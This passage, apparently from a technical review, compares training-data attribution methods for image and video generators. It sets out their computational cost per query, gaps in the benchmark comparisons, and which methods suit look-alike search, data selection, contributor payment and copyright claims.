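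Wang and colleagues note that image platforms typically charge 5–10 cents per image. Assuming an A100 GPU costs $2 an hour, the 21.5 seconds their model takes to generate an image cost about 1.2 cents. Attributing that image with AbU+ would cost $4.56, 46 to 91 times what the customer pays. TRAK would cost 12.5 cents, also more than the customer pays, and D-TRAK would cost 2.6 cents, about twice the cost of generating the image.

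A query to the tuned embedding would cost about a thousandth of a cent. Preparing the embedding would cost about $2,500, or a quarter of a cent per image over a million images. These figures are for a small research model. Building the student's training set took twelve times as much computation for Stable Diffusion, but the cost per image could still be very low for a platform with hundreds of millions of images to attribute.

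TIDE can run faster than the generator because it needs 32 passes through the network, while the sampler in these experiments needs about 64 (32 steps with about two passes each). Liu and colleagues add that TIDE could use activations from generation, so a platform could attribute an image while making it.

### Missing comparisons

NDA, the patch-matching method, is in neither benchmark table. Zhao and colleagues compared it with similarity and gradient methods in their own experiments, on different models and mostly with a different test. Those experiments included D-TRAK, but we can't use it to place NDA in the tables because its position relative to DINO changes from one table to the other. Testing NDA under Liu and colleagues' protocol would take only six new models per dataset and would show how well a method that never uses the generator compares with MUCS and TID.

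The two distilled methods, TIDE and the tuned embedding, have not been compared directly either. TIDE's tests also left out AbU+, the tuned embedding's teacher. A joint test would show whether using the generator's activations makes TIDE more accurate than the tuned embedding, which uses only the picture and its caption.

The largest gap in the evidence is the tuned embedding's accuracy at the scale of commercial generators. Its speed there is well established, but Wang and colleagues' Stable Diffusion results include no retraining test. Even AbU+'s ranking is incomplete at that scale, because scoring all 400 million training images at 15 GPU-hours per 100,000 would take about 60,000 GPU-hours for a single query.

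### Which method suits which need?

CLIP or DINO is enough for finding look-alikes, and SSCD is a sensible addition when the concern is near-copies. A person will usually inspect the results, so a few irrelevant pictures do little harm. Missing a near-copy is more serious, and one that is absent from one encoder's results can appear in another's. In Serrà and colleagues' tests on ArtBench-10, the top 2% of images ranked by CLIP and the top 2% ranked by DINOv2 overlapped by only 28%.

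A shortlist for a slower method can also include many false positives, because the slower method will rank them lower. But the slower method can't recover an influential image that the shortlist left out, so the shortlist should be large. On ArtBench-10, CLIP's top 2% contained only a fifth of the images in MUCS's top 2%, and DINOv2's contained 15%. Wang and colleagues' much larger DINO shortlists lost little at the top of the ranking. A distilled embedding might screen better than DINO because it learns to rank images as the slower method does, but neither group tested this.

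MUCS suits fewer than about ten queries, since it needs no preparation. TID suits a large batch that is ready all at once, and a distilled embedding suits a continuous stream. Adding up scores over thousands of images largely cancels random errors in individual attributions, but not consistent ones. For example, Serrà and colleagues found that AbU, the predecessor of AbU+, repeatedly ranked the same training images highly. On average, its top lists for two different queries shared 26–40% of their images, compared with 2% for random lists and 3–4% for MUCS. A platform using AbU's lists would credit the same few contributors for much of what it generated, however many queries it averaged over.

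Rough scores can also be good enough for choosing fine-tuning data. Wu and colleagues scored video clips at a single noise level, which gave rankings that had a correlation of only 0.66 with those from ten levels. A model fine-tuned on the tenth of the clips they chose this way still scored 47.6% on a benchmark's measure of how much the generated videos move, compared with 41.3% for a random tenth and 42.0% for the full set. Clips chosen with embeddings from V-JEPA, a video encoder, gave 41.6%. That comparison is a little unfair to similarity search, because the researchers used V-JEPA to pick representative clips rather than the ones closest to the motions they wanted.

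A good ranking isn't enough to divide payment fairly, because a fair division also depends on the size of each contributor's influence, which neither distilled method preserves, and on how the contributions combine. Small random errors may be acceptable if each contributor's payment covers many images, but a consistent bias against unusual styles would not be, and a method could have such a bias despite a high average AUC. Methods that value whole contributors, such as SurrogateSHAP, suit payment better when each contributor has separate prompts. Liu and colleagues warn against treating attribution scores as sufficient proof that someone deserves compensation.

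A copyright claim can justify the slowest methods, because a few dollars of computation for one disputed image is far less than the legal costs. It also requires the most accuracy, but the benchmarks support this use least, because the smallest removal in either table was 500 images per query and a claim may concern a single painting. A method could pass that test by choosing 500 images that matter together and still be wrong about most of them individually. Retraining without the claimant's works, using several seeds and random removals of the same size as controls, would test the claim directly. If the model's owner can't or won't do that, a near-copy found by similarity search, along with proof that the original was in the training set, would be stronger evidence of copying than a high influence score.
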